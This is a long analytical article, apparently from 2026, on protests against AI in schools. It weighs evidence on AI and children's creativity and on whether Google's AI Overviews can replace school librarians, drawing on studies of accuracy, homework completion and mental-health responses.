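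Another argument for bargaining is practical. Teachers already use AI, and districts can buy it without a union's approval. If a union refuses to negotiate, its members are left with whatever terms the company sets. If a union wins better terms from one supplier, it can press the next to match them, and the unions did move from Microsoft to Anthropic in two months.

The unions bargained, but they also rejected AI elsewhere. In May the AFT called for bans on screens up to second grade, student-facing AI in elementary schools and companion chatbots for children under 16. Michael Mulgrew, the UFT's president, supports New York's moratorium and told Sparks that teachers trained in AI should examine the materials before anyone considers lifting it. Melinda Person, who leads the AFT's New York State affiliate, accused Google of holding school districts "hostage", as *Google clarifies school AI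 policy, but dispute over student searches remains* reports.

Two members of Class Struggle Education Workers criticised the unions anyway at the New York rally, demanding on their sign that the UFT stop its "collaboration with AI-tycoons". Socialists have long used "collaboration" to accuse union leaders of cooperating with employers they should be fighting. Even a well-drafted licence would not satisfy someone who wants workers to control the technology, because the company would still own it.

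Less radical critics can point to the funding of the academy that published the standard. It is the unions' own training centre for teachers in New York City, and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI fund it through a five-year partnership worth $23 million. It aims to train more than 400,000 teachers by 2030, according to Merod (2026), in *Teachers unions announce AI safety agreement with Microsoft*. The unions have a conflict of interest, even if the terms are good, because they are setting rules for companies that pay for their training programme, and the training may well increase demand for the companies' products. A commentary published by NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, mocked Weingarten's work with Anthropic and objected that the company was encouraging teachers to upload lists of pupils, attendance records and diagnostic data.

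But Fairplay, another children's advocacy group that had criticised Google's plan, applauded the union leaders for the Microsoft agreement, according to Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI*. The charge of collaboration is fairer as a complaint about the unions' independence than as a claim that they have given up on keeping AI away from pupils, since they were asking for bans while they negotiated.

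Pak instead objected that Weingarten had promoted a privacy standard without mentioning AI's other harms. Her union had raised some of those harms in May, but he was right about the limits of a data contract. A company could obey every clause about pupils' records and still sell schools a product that leaves children less able to make up their own stories.

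## Whether AI weakens children's imagination and creativity

Some protesters believed that children become inventive by making things, and that AI takes this away from them. In their call to protest, Action Network's *No to Big Tech Bullies in Our Schools*, the Chicago organisers wrote that instant answers short-circuit the "strenuous tasks of thinking, discovering and creating", which they considered the core of learning. In New York, children carried handmade signs, one of which had a small mouse and the words "No AI in my school!"

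Ethan Sacks, who spoke for Comix Action in New York alongside Naomi Sacks, spent twenty years as a journalist at the New York Daily News before he wrote *Old Man Hawkeye* and several *Star Wars* titles for Marvel. In an earlier interview with CityNet Magazine, *Marvel Writer Ethan Sacks Has a Strong Message About AI*, he objected to companies training AI on artists' work without permission or payment. He also worried about AI's environmental impact and about it replacing artists. An artist could oppose AI for these reasons even if it did children no harm.

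By June 2026, critics were arguing that AI weakens children's imagination and creativity. That month, nearly 500 New York artists, writers and actors were asking the mayor for a two-year moratorium, according to ArtDependence's *NYC Artists, Writers, and Creatives call for a Moratorium on AI* (2026). Kelly Clancy of AIM argued that polished AI output convinces children that they cannot create. The artist Sylvain Souklaye argued that children learn through failure, which AI removes. Critics often add that children get no practice when a tool does the creative work for them, and that work made with AI becomes more alike. Researchers have tested all four claims to some extent, but mostly on adults.

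### When the tool does the making

In *Does AI Squander the Magic of Making Comics in the Classroom?*, Vera Camden and Valentino Zullo, two English professors who teach comics, argue that drawing by hand is a way of thinking, and that AI turns making into "something done for us, and not by us". They are answering a colleague who, when they asked why his students used AI to draw their comics, replied that his course wasn't an art class.

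Part of their case is a judgement about what is worth doing, which no experiment could refute. If drawing a bad comic is valuable in itself, it stays valuable even if pupils who use AI get better marks. They also make a claim about the mind, for which there is a little evidence in very young children. In *The effects of handwriting experience on functional brain development in pre-literate children*, James and Engelhardt (2012) had 15 five-year-olds print, trace and type letters, then scanned their brains. When the children looked at the letters again, areas that adults use for reading became active only for the letters they had printed by hand. This finding is about learning letters, however, which is very different from imagination.

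The more general worry is cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to a tool and so practising it less. Offloading may help a child who struggles with spelling, because dictating a story leaves more attention for the plot. It becomes a problem when the child hands over the part that the exercise was meant to develop.

The best test of this with school pupils is a mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, with nearly 1,000 pupils in the ninth to eleventh grades at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised it, and then they sat an exam without any help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with their books and notes, with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, or with a version that gave hints its designers had prepared with teachers.

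| Practice method | Marks in practice, compared with books and notes | Marks in the unaided exam, compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48 per cent higher | 17 per cent lower |
| Chatbot giving hints | 127 per cent higher | No significant difference |

Many pupils with the ordinary chatbot simply asked it for the answer. They did not realise they had learned less, which weakens the case for letting pupils judge for themselves when AI is helping. The chatbot was also wrong about half the time. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so a pupil today would copy fewer errors but would also have less reason to work through the answer and check it.

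Kreijkes and colleagues (2025) found something similar for reading in England in *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*. They gave 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 two passages to study and tested them three days later. Pupils who took notes, with or without a chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who only discussed the passage with the chatbot. Most pupils still preferred the chatbot and thought it had helped them more.

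Neither trial asked anyone to invent anything. Essay writing is closer to invention, and campaigners against AI in schools often cite a study of it, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025). Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 54 adults aged 18 to 39 from universities around Boston and divided them into three groups of 18. One group wrote short essays with ChatGPT, another with ordinary web search, and the last with no tools. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people who had used ChatGPT could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two in each of the other groups.

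The researchers also recorded electrical activity in the brain, and found the weakest connections between regions in people using ChatGPT and the strongest in those writing unaided. A brain with less to do usually shows less activity, as it would in someone using a calculator, so this does not prove damage, though many headlines said it did. In a later session, nine people who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it, and their brain activity still looked weaker than that of practised unaided writers. That would be more worrying if it held up, but nine people is a small sample. The failure to quote is the more useful result for a teacher, because someone who can't remember a sentence of an essay minutes after finishing it probably did not compose much of it.

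Two studies directly tested whether people become less inventive after using AI, and their results conflict. One of them, *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar and colleagues, 2025), reports two experiments with 1,100 adults. In the first, participants thought up unusual uses for everyday objects. In the second, they looked for a word that connected three others. Some had help from AI that gave them answers or ideas, some had AI that coached them, and some had no AI. Everyone then did a final round alone. AI improved some people's performance while they used it, but in the final round those who had used it, including those it had coached, tended to do worse than those who never had.

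In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), Liu and colleagues studied 61 college students in China. For five days, half of them did creative tasks with ChatGPT and half without, and the ChatGPT users did better throughout. When the users worked without ChatGPT on the seventh and thirtieth days, their performance fell back to where it had started, but no lower.

An adult who falls back to the starting point has lost nothing, but a child is supposed to be improving. A nine-year-old who spends two years asking a chatbot for stories and then writes only as well as before has missed two years of improvement. An experiment lasting a few weeks cannot measure that loss, because even children who do all their own writing improve very little in that time. There is good evidence that practice matters in mathematics and reading, and it would be odd if children could learn storytelling without it. No one knows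 how much AI a child would have to use before it made a difference.

### Whether polished output puts children off

Clancy's claim is about confidence rather than skill. A child draws a lopsided horse, sees a perfect one appear on the screen in seconds, and decides there's no point in drawing. Organisers of the Caption comics festival have the same fear for beginners of any age. In a statement published by the comics site Broken Frontier, they worry that technology companies are persuading people their own skills will never be good enough, and that "this will stop new creators from trying". They also assure readers that a stick-figure comic of their own is a million times better than anything AI makes.

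Excellent work can discourage people. In *Discouraged by Peer Excellence* (2016), Rogers and Feller studied 5,740 people taking an online course in which students marked one another's essays. Students who happened to be given outstanding essays to mark were more likely to drop out. A follow-up experiment suggested that this was because they took those essays as typical and concluded that they could not reach the standard.

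But they were comparing themselves with fellow students, and a child may not see a machine as a rival. People still learn chess even though a phone can beat every human player, and children have always drawn despite having professionally illustrated books. Clancy could reply that AI, unlike a picture book, takes the child's own idea and finishes it better while the child is still working on it. The comparison may also hurt more if classmates hand in AI work as their own, because the child then seems to be competing with other children.

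The studies in which researchers watched children use these tools are small, and their findings are mixed. Newman and colleagues (2024), in *"I want it to talk like Darth Vader"*, held creative workshops with 12 children aged 7 to 13. They found that AI could support children's belief in their own ability to create, but this depended on the setting, including whether the children understood the tool and had people around to help. Because attentive researchers were with the children, the study is better evidence of what AI can do for confidence in good conditions than of what it does during ordinary homework.

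The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, ran workshops with about 40 Scottish children aged 9 to 11 for *Understanding the Impacts of Generative AI Use on Children* (2025). Given a choice between AI and ordinary art materials, most of the children chose the art materials. Some were upset when the AI produced pictures of people who looked nothing like them. The LEGO Group, which sells building toys, supported the research, but the children made the choice themselves. Their choice doesn't suggest that they had lost faith in their ability to make things. But a one-day workshop with art materials provided can't show how a year of using AI at home affects a child.

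Oxford University Press surveyed 2,000 British pupils aged 13 to 18 for *Teaching the AI Native Generation* (2025). About one in four agreed that AI made it too easy to find answers without doing the work, and 12 per cent agreed that it limited their creative thinking. The second figure ought to be higher if Clancy is right about most children, although a child who has given up drawing may not blame AI for it. This claim has the least direct evidence of the four, but it is one of the easier ones to test. A researcher could show AI pictures to one group of children but not another, and count how many in each group chose to draw the next day.

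### Why work made with AI grows alike

The experiment that made this claim famous is now fairly old. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 adults to write an eight-sentence story. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one starting idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories, at first without knowing which writers had used AI.

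Access to five AI ideas raised the stories' ratings for novelty by about 8 per cent and for usefulness (roughly, whether the story suited its readers and could be published) by about 9 per cent. But the stories written with AI ideas were about a tenth more similar to one another in meaning, as measured by software, than those written without.

Stories could be rated more original even as they became more alike, because each reader judged only a few and could not see how often an idea appeared across all of them. Suppose that four pupils each write a story alone, then another with help from the same chatbot, and that a reader scores each story out of 10.

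| Pupil (invented) | Plot written alone | Score | Plot written with AI | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A dog learns to read | 4 | A map leads to buried treasure | 6 |
| Ben | A bakery opens on the moon | 5 | A map leads to buried treasure | 7 |
| Cara | Twins swap schools | 6 | A map leads to buried treasure | 7 |
| Dev | A bus never stops | 7 | A whale swallows a ship | 8 |

Every pupil's score goes up, and the average rises from 5.5 to 7. But the four pupils, who each had a different plot when they worked alone, produce only two plots with AI, and three of the six possible pairs of pupils now share one. Ana has no reason to give up the chatbot, because her own story has improved and she may never see Ben's. Only the teacher who reads all four stories will notice that they have become less varied.

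Later research mostly agrees with Doshi and Hauser. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies covering 8,214 participants. People using AI produced work that was somewhat more creative, by 0.27 standard deviations, which puts the average AI user ahead of about 61 per cent of people working without it. Their work was also less varied, by a much larger 0.86 standard deviations.

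The effect isn't inevitable. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) showed more than 800 people ideas from earlier participants, in some cases mixed with ideas from ChatGPT, then asked them for one of their own. The people who saw many AI ideas produced a more varied set of ideas than those who saw none, though the individual ideas were no more creative. A likely reason for the difference is that these participants saw several examples and then had to think of something else, instead of building on a suggestion. A teacher could use AI in the same way by putting ten AI plots on the board and forbidding the class to use any of them.

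If a class's stories are alike, the loss is mainly to readers and to a culture that needs some people to come up with odd ideas. Ana might learn just as much from writing about treasure as about the dog. The similarity matters to the children's imaginations only if they go on thinking alike after they stop using the AI. Liu and colleagues found this in their college students, whose ideas were still more similar on the thirtieth day, long after their scores had returned to normal. That is the most troubling result in this group of studies, but it comes from 61 young adults, and somebody should repeat the study with children before a school board relies on it.

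### What children learn from failing

Souklaye's argument resembles a respectable idea in education research called productive failure. A teacher gives pupils a problem they don't yet know how to solve, lets them struggle and mostly fail, and only then explains the method. Pupils learn from the struggle what they don't understand, so the explanation makes more sense to them.

In *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, Sinha and Kapur (2021) reviewed 53 studies of teaching in which pupils try a problem before the teacher explains it. On average, these pupils did 0.36 standard deviations better than those who had the explanation first. Children in the second to fifth grades, though, tended to learn more if the teacher explained first. Seven-year-olds often know too little to see what went wrong when they fail, so failing is less likely to help them. This is awkward for the protesters,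 who are most anxious to protect younger children.

These studies were mainly about mathematics and science, where there is a correct method to explain afterwards, but a drawing has no correct version. A child whose horse looks like a dog can rub out the legs and try again, or decide that it is a dog, which is arguably the more imaginative choice. If AI produces a good horse at once, the child has no reason to do either.

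Children still experience some kinds of failure with an image generator. They often have to ask several times before they get what they had in mind, as some of the Scottish children found, and they may learn something about describing a picture precisely. But they don't draw the picture themselves, so they can't study it to find mistakes in their own drawing.

The Turkish trial suggests that a chatbot can be designed to leave pupils some of the hard work. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints did no worse in the exam than those who had practised from books, so withholding the answer seems to have prevented the harm. They also did no better, despite much higher marks in practice. On this evidence, a school might expect Google's Guided Learning, which also withholds the answer, to be harmless for mathematics homework, and perhaps helpful, given the gains in the tutoring trials that supporters of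 classroom AI cite. None of these trials shows how it would affect a child who is stuck on a story.

### AI as a source of ideas

Defenders of AI reply, with good reason, that many children don't create much without it. They write two sentences and stop. A tool that suggests a first line might get them started, and they would get more practice than if they gave up.

Google makes this case mostly through teachers' stories. In Google's *Our AI Literacy Day recap*, a social studies teacher from the South Bronx proposes using Gemini to build virtual worlds in which pupils could experience historical periods. Another teacher used NotebookLM, Google's AI tool for working with documents, to produce texts and pictures about perseverance and strength, to help her pupils write better about these abstract themes. After a summit on AI in New York, Google wrote that teachers had explored how AI Mode and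 NotebookLM could "spark curiosity". In the perseverance example, the pupils still do the writing and the AI only provides the stimulus, so much of the objection about lost practice doesn't apply. But a company choosing examples for its own blog will leave out lessons that failed, and neither story includes a comparison with a class that used ordinary pictures.

Doshi and Hauser provide firmer evidence. They gave everyone a short test of verbal creativity before the writing began, and the people who did badly on it gained the most from AI. When these people had five AI ideas to choose from, readers rated their stories up to 26.6 per cent better written and 15.2 per cent less boring. This put their stories roughly level with those of the more creative writers, who gained little. If children respond in the same way, AI would be most useful to the hesitant ones.

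But a better story doesn't prove that the writer has become more creative. Readers rated stories written with AI's help, and nobody asked the less creative writers to write another one alone. Kumar's experiments, which did include a final round without help, are the reason to be cautious. A teacher can also help a stuck child without AI, by asking a question or by handing out a picture of a strange door and asking who lives behind it. To justify using AI, someone would have to show that it works better than prompts like these, or that it reaches children when no adult is there to offer one.

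The reply is strongest for children who have ideas but struggle to carry them out. A child who has worked out a whole comic but cannot hold a pencil may be able to create it by describing each panel to an AI. Camden and Zullo's defence of working by hand offers little to this child. Children in the Turing workshops also thought that the technology could support classmates with additional learning needs. A moratorium covering every pupil would deprive such children of something useful, so it needs an exception for them.

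### The Brookings study

Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, weighed these benefits against the risks in *A New Direction for Students in an AI World* (Burns and colleagues, 2026). They carried out a premortem on generative AI in children's education. In business, a team doing a premortem imagines that its project has already failed and works out why, while there's still time to change course. The researchers consulted more than 500 pupils, parents, teachers and technology specialists in 50 countries, and reviewed more than 400 studies.

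They judged that the risks currently outweigh the benefits because the risks affect the abilities and relationships a child needs in order to learn at all. Harm to these can prevent the child from ever enjoying the benefits, which include help with writing and more time for teachers. They were especially concerned that a pupil who lets AI do the thinking gets worse at it and then needs the AI more. They also reported teachers' views that AI can spark creativity and help pupils get over writer's block, as long as it supports the pupils' own efforts.

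This is serious support for the protesters, but the method is biased towards finding risks. People asked to imagine failure will think of ways to fail, and even a premortem about public libraries would turn up many risks. The researchers also looked for benefits, which partly makes up for this. Still, there is no common scale for weighing a lost habit of thinking against an hour saved, so the verdict is an informed judgement and not a measurement. Many of the available studies tested adults or university students, as most of those on creativity do.

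The researchers also thought the balance could change. They wanted schools to teach pupils about AI, companies to design tools that make children think, and governments to protect children in the meantime. A protester can fairly cite them for the view that schools have moved too fast, but they are a poor source for AIM's slogan about getting AI out of schools altogether.

### From chatbots to AI Overviews

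Almost all of these experiments tested chatbots, so they apply most directly to Gemini. In April, before New York announced its moratorium, Haimson (2026), co-chair of the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, complained that the city's education department had put Gemini on its website for teachers and was encouraging them to assign it to pupils. A ten-year-old who writes a story with Gemini is doing much the same thing as the adults Doshi and Hauser studied. The results should also apply to AI Mode, which is effectively a chatbot.

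AI Overviews are different. A child who is drawing an octopus and searches for how many hearts it has gets the answer, three, and goes back to drawing. The summary supplies a fact, and the child still does the creative work. If the same child searches for "ideas for a story about an octopus", the summary may be a list of plots, and the evidence about sameness becomes relevant. Thirty children who search for that at school are likely to see much the same list. With ordinary search they would have to choose a link, but most people click on one near the top, so it didn't produce much variety either.

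*Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning* (2025) did test AI Overviews. Melumad and Yun asked adults to look up a practical subject, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, and then write advice for a friend. More than 10,000 people took part across the experiments. Those who had read AI summaries put less effort into their advice, and it was shorter and less original than the advice of people who had followed links. The pattern was the same in an experiment where everybody used Google and the only difference was whether they learned from an AI Overview or from the usual list of links.

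This is the closest evidence available on the November dispute, and it supports the protesters. It also fits the Boston essay study, in which the web search group used nearly AI-free search because the researchers had added "-ai" to their queries. That group remembered their own sentences just as well as the people who had used no tools. But writing gardening advice takes only modest creativity, and the participants were all adults who had learned to read and write without AI.

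Children might be affected more, since they have fewer ideas of their own to compare with the summary and are less likely to doubt it, or less, if they skip the text and go straight to the pictures. The calls to protest in Chicago and New York both cited a test by Common Sense Media in which the AI features in Google Search completed children's homework every time. That shows Search can do a child's homework, which is enough to worry a teacher, but the test didn't measure how using it affects children.

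Researchers could now test whether AI weakens children's imagination and creativity by comparing school districts. Los Angeles has removed AI Overviews from its pupils' laptops, while other large districts have kept them. Researchers could collect stories and drawings from similar classes in both kinds of district over the school year, then compare how varied the work is and how well the children do without their laptops. The comparison would be imperfect, because districts differ in other ways and pupils can use AI at home, but it would provide evidence about children.

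## School librarians and AI search

Librarians worry that children who use AI search won't learn to do research, much as artists worry about drawing. A pupil who gets a finished answer has less reason to look for sources, compare them or ask who wrote them, and children learn these skills by practising. Librarians also say that every school should employ someone to teach research, and many schools don't.

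There is little record of what librarians said at the November rallies. Pak lists a group called Librarians Equal Equity among those in New York, but he gives most of his space to politicians, parents and children. The name is very close to that of Librarians = Literacy (pronounced "Librarians Equal Literacy"), which wants the city's schools to have certified librarians and the money to pay them. Its co-founder Jenny Fox, a children's author and public school parent, described its work in WNYC's *Advocating for More School Librarians*. Fox also called the loss of librarians an "equity issue" in written testimony. Pak may have got the name wrong, or these may be two separate groups.

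Fox was protesting about librarians well before Google's announcement, but her complaint then was about the city's budget, not Google. One January day she led 60 kindergarten and first-grade pupils to the steps of the city's education department, Truthout reported. She dressed as Carmen Sandiego, the fictional thief whom children hunt across the world, and her sign read "Where In New York Are All the School Librarians?"

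Librarians have made the case against AI search elsewhere. Fox told Chalkbeat, in *Less than 15% of NYC schools have a full-time librarian. Does yours?* (2026), that librarians teach children media literacy, online safety and "how to vet an article for truthfulness". Arlene Laverde, the librarian at Townsend Harris High School in Queens, told CBS News that schools without a librarian "don't know what they're missing". A newsletter for school librarians addressed AI directly in April 2026, in a passage reproduced in Stephen's Lighthouse's *Concerns grow over accuracy of AI-generated search results* (2026). It warned that when AI-written answers replace ordinary results, pupils lose sight of the sources and so find it harder to judge what to believe.

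### One question, two ways of answering it

Pilgrim (2026), in *Searching Smarter in the Age of AI*, works through a typical school question, "What created the Dust Bowl?" A 12-year-old might have to write a page about the Dust Bowl, the part of the Great Plains where dust storms ruined farms in the 1930s.

A good librarian starts by finding out what the pupil needs, which the profession calls a reference interview, whereas an AI Overview starts from the words in the search box. Google's software retrieves web pages on the subject, and a language model combines and paraphrases them, sometimes adding information from its training. Google shows links beside the text.

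| Step | With a librarian (imagined) | With an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the question | Asks about the assignment, and learns that the teacher wants to know whether the weather or the farmers were to blame | Uses the question as typed |
| Finding sources | Suggests an encyclopaedia article, then a state historical society's page and a farmer's memoir | Retrieves web pages |
| Producing an answer | The pupil reads the sources and writes one | The model writes a short summary |
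| Judging the sources | Asks who wrote each one and why, and what to do when two disagree | Shows links, which the pupil may or may not open |
| What happens next | The pupil comes back with a draft or another question | Google offers to continue in AI Mode |

The second row from the bottom matters most for this question because historians disagree about the causes. There was a severe drought, but farmers had also ploughed up the grass that held the soil in place. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026), the test report the organisers cited in November, explains that a summary of many pages tends to keep what most of them repeat and lose dissenting studies and unresolved debates. An AI Overview, like a short textbook entry, could name both causes correctly and still leave the pupil unaware that historians disagree about them.

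AI Mode gave a useful answer to Pilgrim's follow-up question about what "severely affected areas" meant. The answer covered the loss of topsoil and the migration to California, included a map, and ended with two related topics to explore. Some pupils who would be too shy to ask an adult what a phrase means might ask AI search instead. It also answers within seconds and is available at nine in the evening, when the library is shut.

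The table favors the librarian by assuming one who is skilled, available and in the building. It also slightly understates what the AI Overview offers, because a pupil can open the menu beside it to see more about where the text came from. Pilgrim wants teachers to show children this menu and have them look for museums and historical societies among the links, which few 12-year-olds will do until somebody teaches them.

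### How often AI Overviews are wrong

Eng reported during the November dispute that AI Overviews are inaccurate about 10 per cent of the time. The figure comes from an analysis that the New York Times commissioned from Oumi, an AI start-up, and published in April 2026; the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* is a full reprint. Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the model behind the summaries. The answers were right 85 per cent of the time in October and 91 per cent in February, so Eng's figure is the February error rate of 9 per cent, rounded up.

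Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, an OpenAI test made up of short factual questions with one accepted answer each, so an error means a wrong fact. Google's AI Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. For another question, Google linked to the right page, a list of members of the Classical Music Hall of Fame that included the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, but stated in its summary that there was no record of him.

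Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't resemble what people search for. The second objection is fair. As The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* explains, OpenAI kept only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so the error rate on ordinary school questions should be lower. Oumi also marked the answers with its own AI, which can make mistakes. Google has released better models since February, which probably lowers the error rate further.

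Still, a small error rate adds up over a school project. If each answer has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that 20 answers are all correct is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent, so the chance of at least one wrong answer is about 88 per cent.

| Chance that any one answer is wrong | Average number wrong in 20 | Chance of at least one wrong in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 0.4 | 33 per cent |
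| 5 per cent | 1 | 64 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 2 | 88 per cent |
| 15 per cent | 3 | 96 per cent |

This calculation treats the questions as independent, meaning that one wrong answer doesn't make another more likely. However, a pupil's 20 questions are often about a single subject, and errors may be concentrated in its more obscure topics. More pupils would then get no wrong answers and the others would get several, though the average number per pupil would stay the same.

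Common Sense Media's testers asked questions closer to schoolwork between May and July 2026. They rated 92 per cent of the history answers from AI Overviews and AI Mode as adequate or better. On facts such as who holds an office, AI Overviews were right 85 to 90 per cent of the time and AI Mode 90 to 100 per cent.

The results were much worse when the question contained a mistake, with AI Overviews rejecting a false premise only about half the time, against roughly 80 per cent for AI Mode. When asked about a Supreme Court ruling on pupils' data "last Thursday", the AI Overview described a unanimous decision and named a defendant, though there had been no such ruling. A librarian who had never heard of the ruling would probably ask where the pupil had read about it. Children often start from a half-remembered fact, so this weakness may matter more in a school than the headline error rate.

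None of this proves that pupils would learn fewer false things from a list of links. Oumi didn't test what people conclude after reading ordinary search results or put its questions to librarians, who also make mistakes.

### Whether pupils can check the answer

An occasional error does less harm if the reader can catch it, and Google advises people to double-check in the fine print under each AI Overview. Readers would naturally start with the links, but Oumi found that the links did not fully support 37 per cent of the correct answers in October and 56 per cent in February.

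Between October and February, Google's summaries became more accurate but harder to verify. About 54 of every 100 answers in October were both right and fully supported by the linked pages, compared with about 40 in February. A pupil who followed the advice in the fine print would often have found that the linked pages weren't enough to confirm whether an answer was right.

Most people do not check. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* draws on the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Researchers repeated the adults' 68,879 Google searches in April, and 18 per cent produced an AI summary.

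| What people did after the search | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on an ordinary result | 8 per cent of visits | 15 per cent |
| Clicked on a link inside the summary | 1 per cent | Not applicable |
| Stopped browsing | 26 per cent | 16 per cent |

Google dismissed the study as having "a flawed methodology" and an unrepresentative set of searches, according to PPC Land. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference in Pew's comparison, because Google produced them for 60 per cent of searches that began with a word like "who" or "why" but for only 8 per cent of one- or two-word searches. Somebody who asks when a battle took place wants a date, and might not have clicked on anything even without a summary. The 1 per cent figure doesn't depend on that comparison, and it is more worrying for a librarian.

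These were adults searching for their own purposes. A pupil whose teacher requires three sources has a reason to click on results, while one who only has to fill in a worksheet has less reason than most adults. Even without a summary, 85 per cent of visits did not lead to a click on a result, so a plain list of links did not make people careful readers.

Critics of AI search also complain about the quality of its sources. Common Sense Media audited more than 2,100 citations and found that 29 per cent led to sites such as Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, where nobody checks what people post. Google displayed these in the same way as peer-reviewed research. But ordinary search has the same problem. In Pew's data, Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together made up 15 per cent of the sources in AI summaries and 17 per cent of those in the standard results, while government sites were more common in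 the summaries. AI-free search would give pupils much the same mixture of websites, although they would see the name of each site before reading its content.

AI Overviews are also difficult for teachers because the text changes. When Common Sense Media's testers repeated identical history questions, 43 per cent of the repeated searches produced answers that differed materially in accuracy, depth or point of view. A pupil who asked who made the first accurate world map could get an answer about European cartographers, while another pupil got a longer one that included other traditions. Most of these differences were probably not contradictions, given the good marks for history overall. But a teacher who tries a search the night before can't know what the class will read in the morning, as they could if a librarian had chosen an encyclopaedia article.

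### The tests on homework and distress

The homework result that the organisers quoted applies only to AI Mode. Common Sense Media's testers gave it 180 assignments, half mathematics problem sets and half humanities essays, and it produced something a pupil could hand in for every one. They tested whether AI Mode would do the work and did not report what marks the work would have earned. Robbie Torney, who leads the organisation's work on AI, told Klein (2026), in *Scathing Analysis Concludes Google Search’s AI Tools Are Bad for Kids*, that Google's Gemini apps had sometimes pushed back and suggested working on the problem together, which AI Mode never did.

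Common Sense Media recommended that Google redirect such requests from pupils towards help with learning, and asked for AI-free search as an option for schools. Four months later, Google announced Guided Learning, which sounds very similar to the first proposal.

The results on mental health were more serious. The testers wrote 652 prompts on the subject and judged that, for each feature, 214 of them clearly called for a helpline number or a referral to a doctor. AI Overviews gave a helpline or referral in 58 per cent of these cases and AI Mode in 77 per cent, while Common Sense Media requires 95 per cent. Both features sometimes recommended an eating disorders helpline that had closed in 2023. When prompts expressed suicidal thoughts, AI Mode gave a helpline or referral 96 per cent of the time, but AI Overviews responded properly to only 71 per cent of explicit statements and about half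 of the indirect ones.

Google told Klein that it could not reproduce many of the results, that the queries were "ambiguous and contrived", and that treating an ambiguous remark as a crisis could itself do harm. Common Sense Media cites research finding that asking people about suicide does not harm them. If the same is true of offering a helpline number, the software should lean towards offering one, because failing to offer it to someone who needs it may do great harm.

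There are better reasons for caution about the figures. The testers used home accounts set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old, and Google may treat a school account differently. After seeing a draft, Google reported changes that Common Sense Media had not verified when it published. The institute that ran the tests gets some of its money from industry, including companies whose products it reviews, though it says it alone controls its findings.

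Librarians can help in only some cases. One who notices that a pupil keeps looking up extreme diets can speak to the child or fetch a counsellor, which a search feature cannot do. But some children search for things they would never tell an adult, often at home and at night, when no librarian is available. A box that reliably shows the right telephone number is more useful to them. Google already shows such a box above some ordinary results, and Common Sense Media considers it safer than AI-written text.

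### Whether librarians improve results

In her testimony, Fox cited more than sixty studies from 34 states that link strong school libraries to better test scores, graduation rates and preparation for college. She added that pupils from historically underserved groups gained the most. Chalkbeat also mentions a study in which schools that lost librarians had lower reading scores.

Many studies agree, but most compare schools that also differ in other ways. Wealthier schools can more easily afford a librarian, and their pupils tend to do better anyway. Fox's own testimony includes a gap of about six percentage points between high-poverty schools and others in New York. A librarian told Chalkbeat reporter Shen-Berro that the shortage had most affected pupils of colour and those from low-income families.

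Some invented numbers show how misleading this can be. Suppose a city has 100 rich schools with an average mark of 70 and 100 poor schools with an average of 50, and librarians have no effect on marks. If 80 of the rich schools have a librarian but only 20 of the poor ones do, schools with librarians will average 66 and those without will average 54, and a careless researcher would credit librarians with the 12-mark difference.

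Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing schools with similar levels of poverty. But they can't easily measure whether a school hired a librarian because its principal cares about reading, and a principal like that probably does other things to help. Following the same school before and after it loses a librarian is a better method, but principals usually cut librarians when money is short. Sayigh, a librarian, told Education Week (2018) that principals were trying to keep enough classroom teachers on a shrinking budget and librarians were "among the first people who were dropped". If reading scores then fall, the cause may be the loss of the librarian or of whatever else the school cut that year.

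A city about to hire librarians could find out much more by assigning them to schools at random. New York, for example, could choose 100 schools at random from those without a librarian, hire one for each, and compare them with the rest two years later. It could test how well pupils read, spot false claims, and recognize unreliable websites. Librarians fear that AI search will weaken the last two skills, and studies of overall attainment provide little evidence about them.

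A good librarian probably helps, because direct teaching generally does, but estimates of how much are not very reliable. The protesters also can't use these studies to prove that librarians serve pupils better than AI search, since the studies compared schools with and without librarians.

### Schools that have no librarian

One objection to the librarians' argument is that most pupils in New York have no school librarian to ask. The city's education department published its first count of school librarians in December 2025, after the City Council passed a law requiring it.

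| New York City public schools, first official count | Number |
|---|---|
| Schools | 1,614 |
| Schools with a library | 1,016 |
| Full-time librarians | 273 |
| Part-time librarians | 12 |

That is about one full-time librarian for every six schools. The share of schools with one is lower, below 15 per cent according to Chalkbeat's headline, presumably because some schools employ more than one. The number of librarians may be rising slowly. Officials had told the council the previous spring that there were about 250 certified librarians, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Current state of school librarians and libraries in NYC public schools* (2025). Hoodline's *Most NYC Schools Are Flying Blind Without Librarians, City Data Show* (2026), an AI-assisted local report, gives 287 full-time librarians in June 2026.

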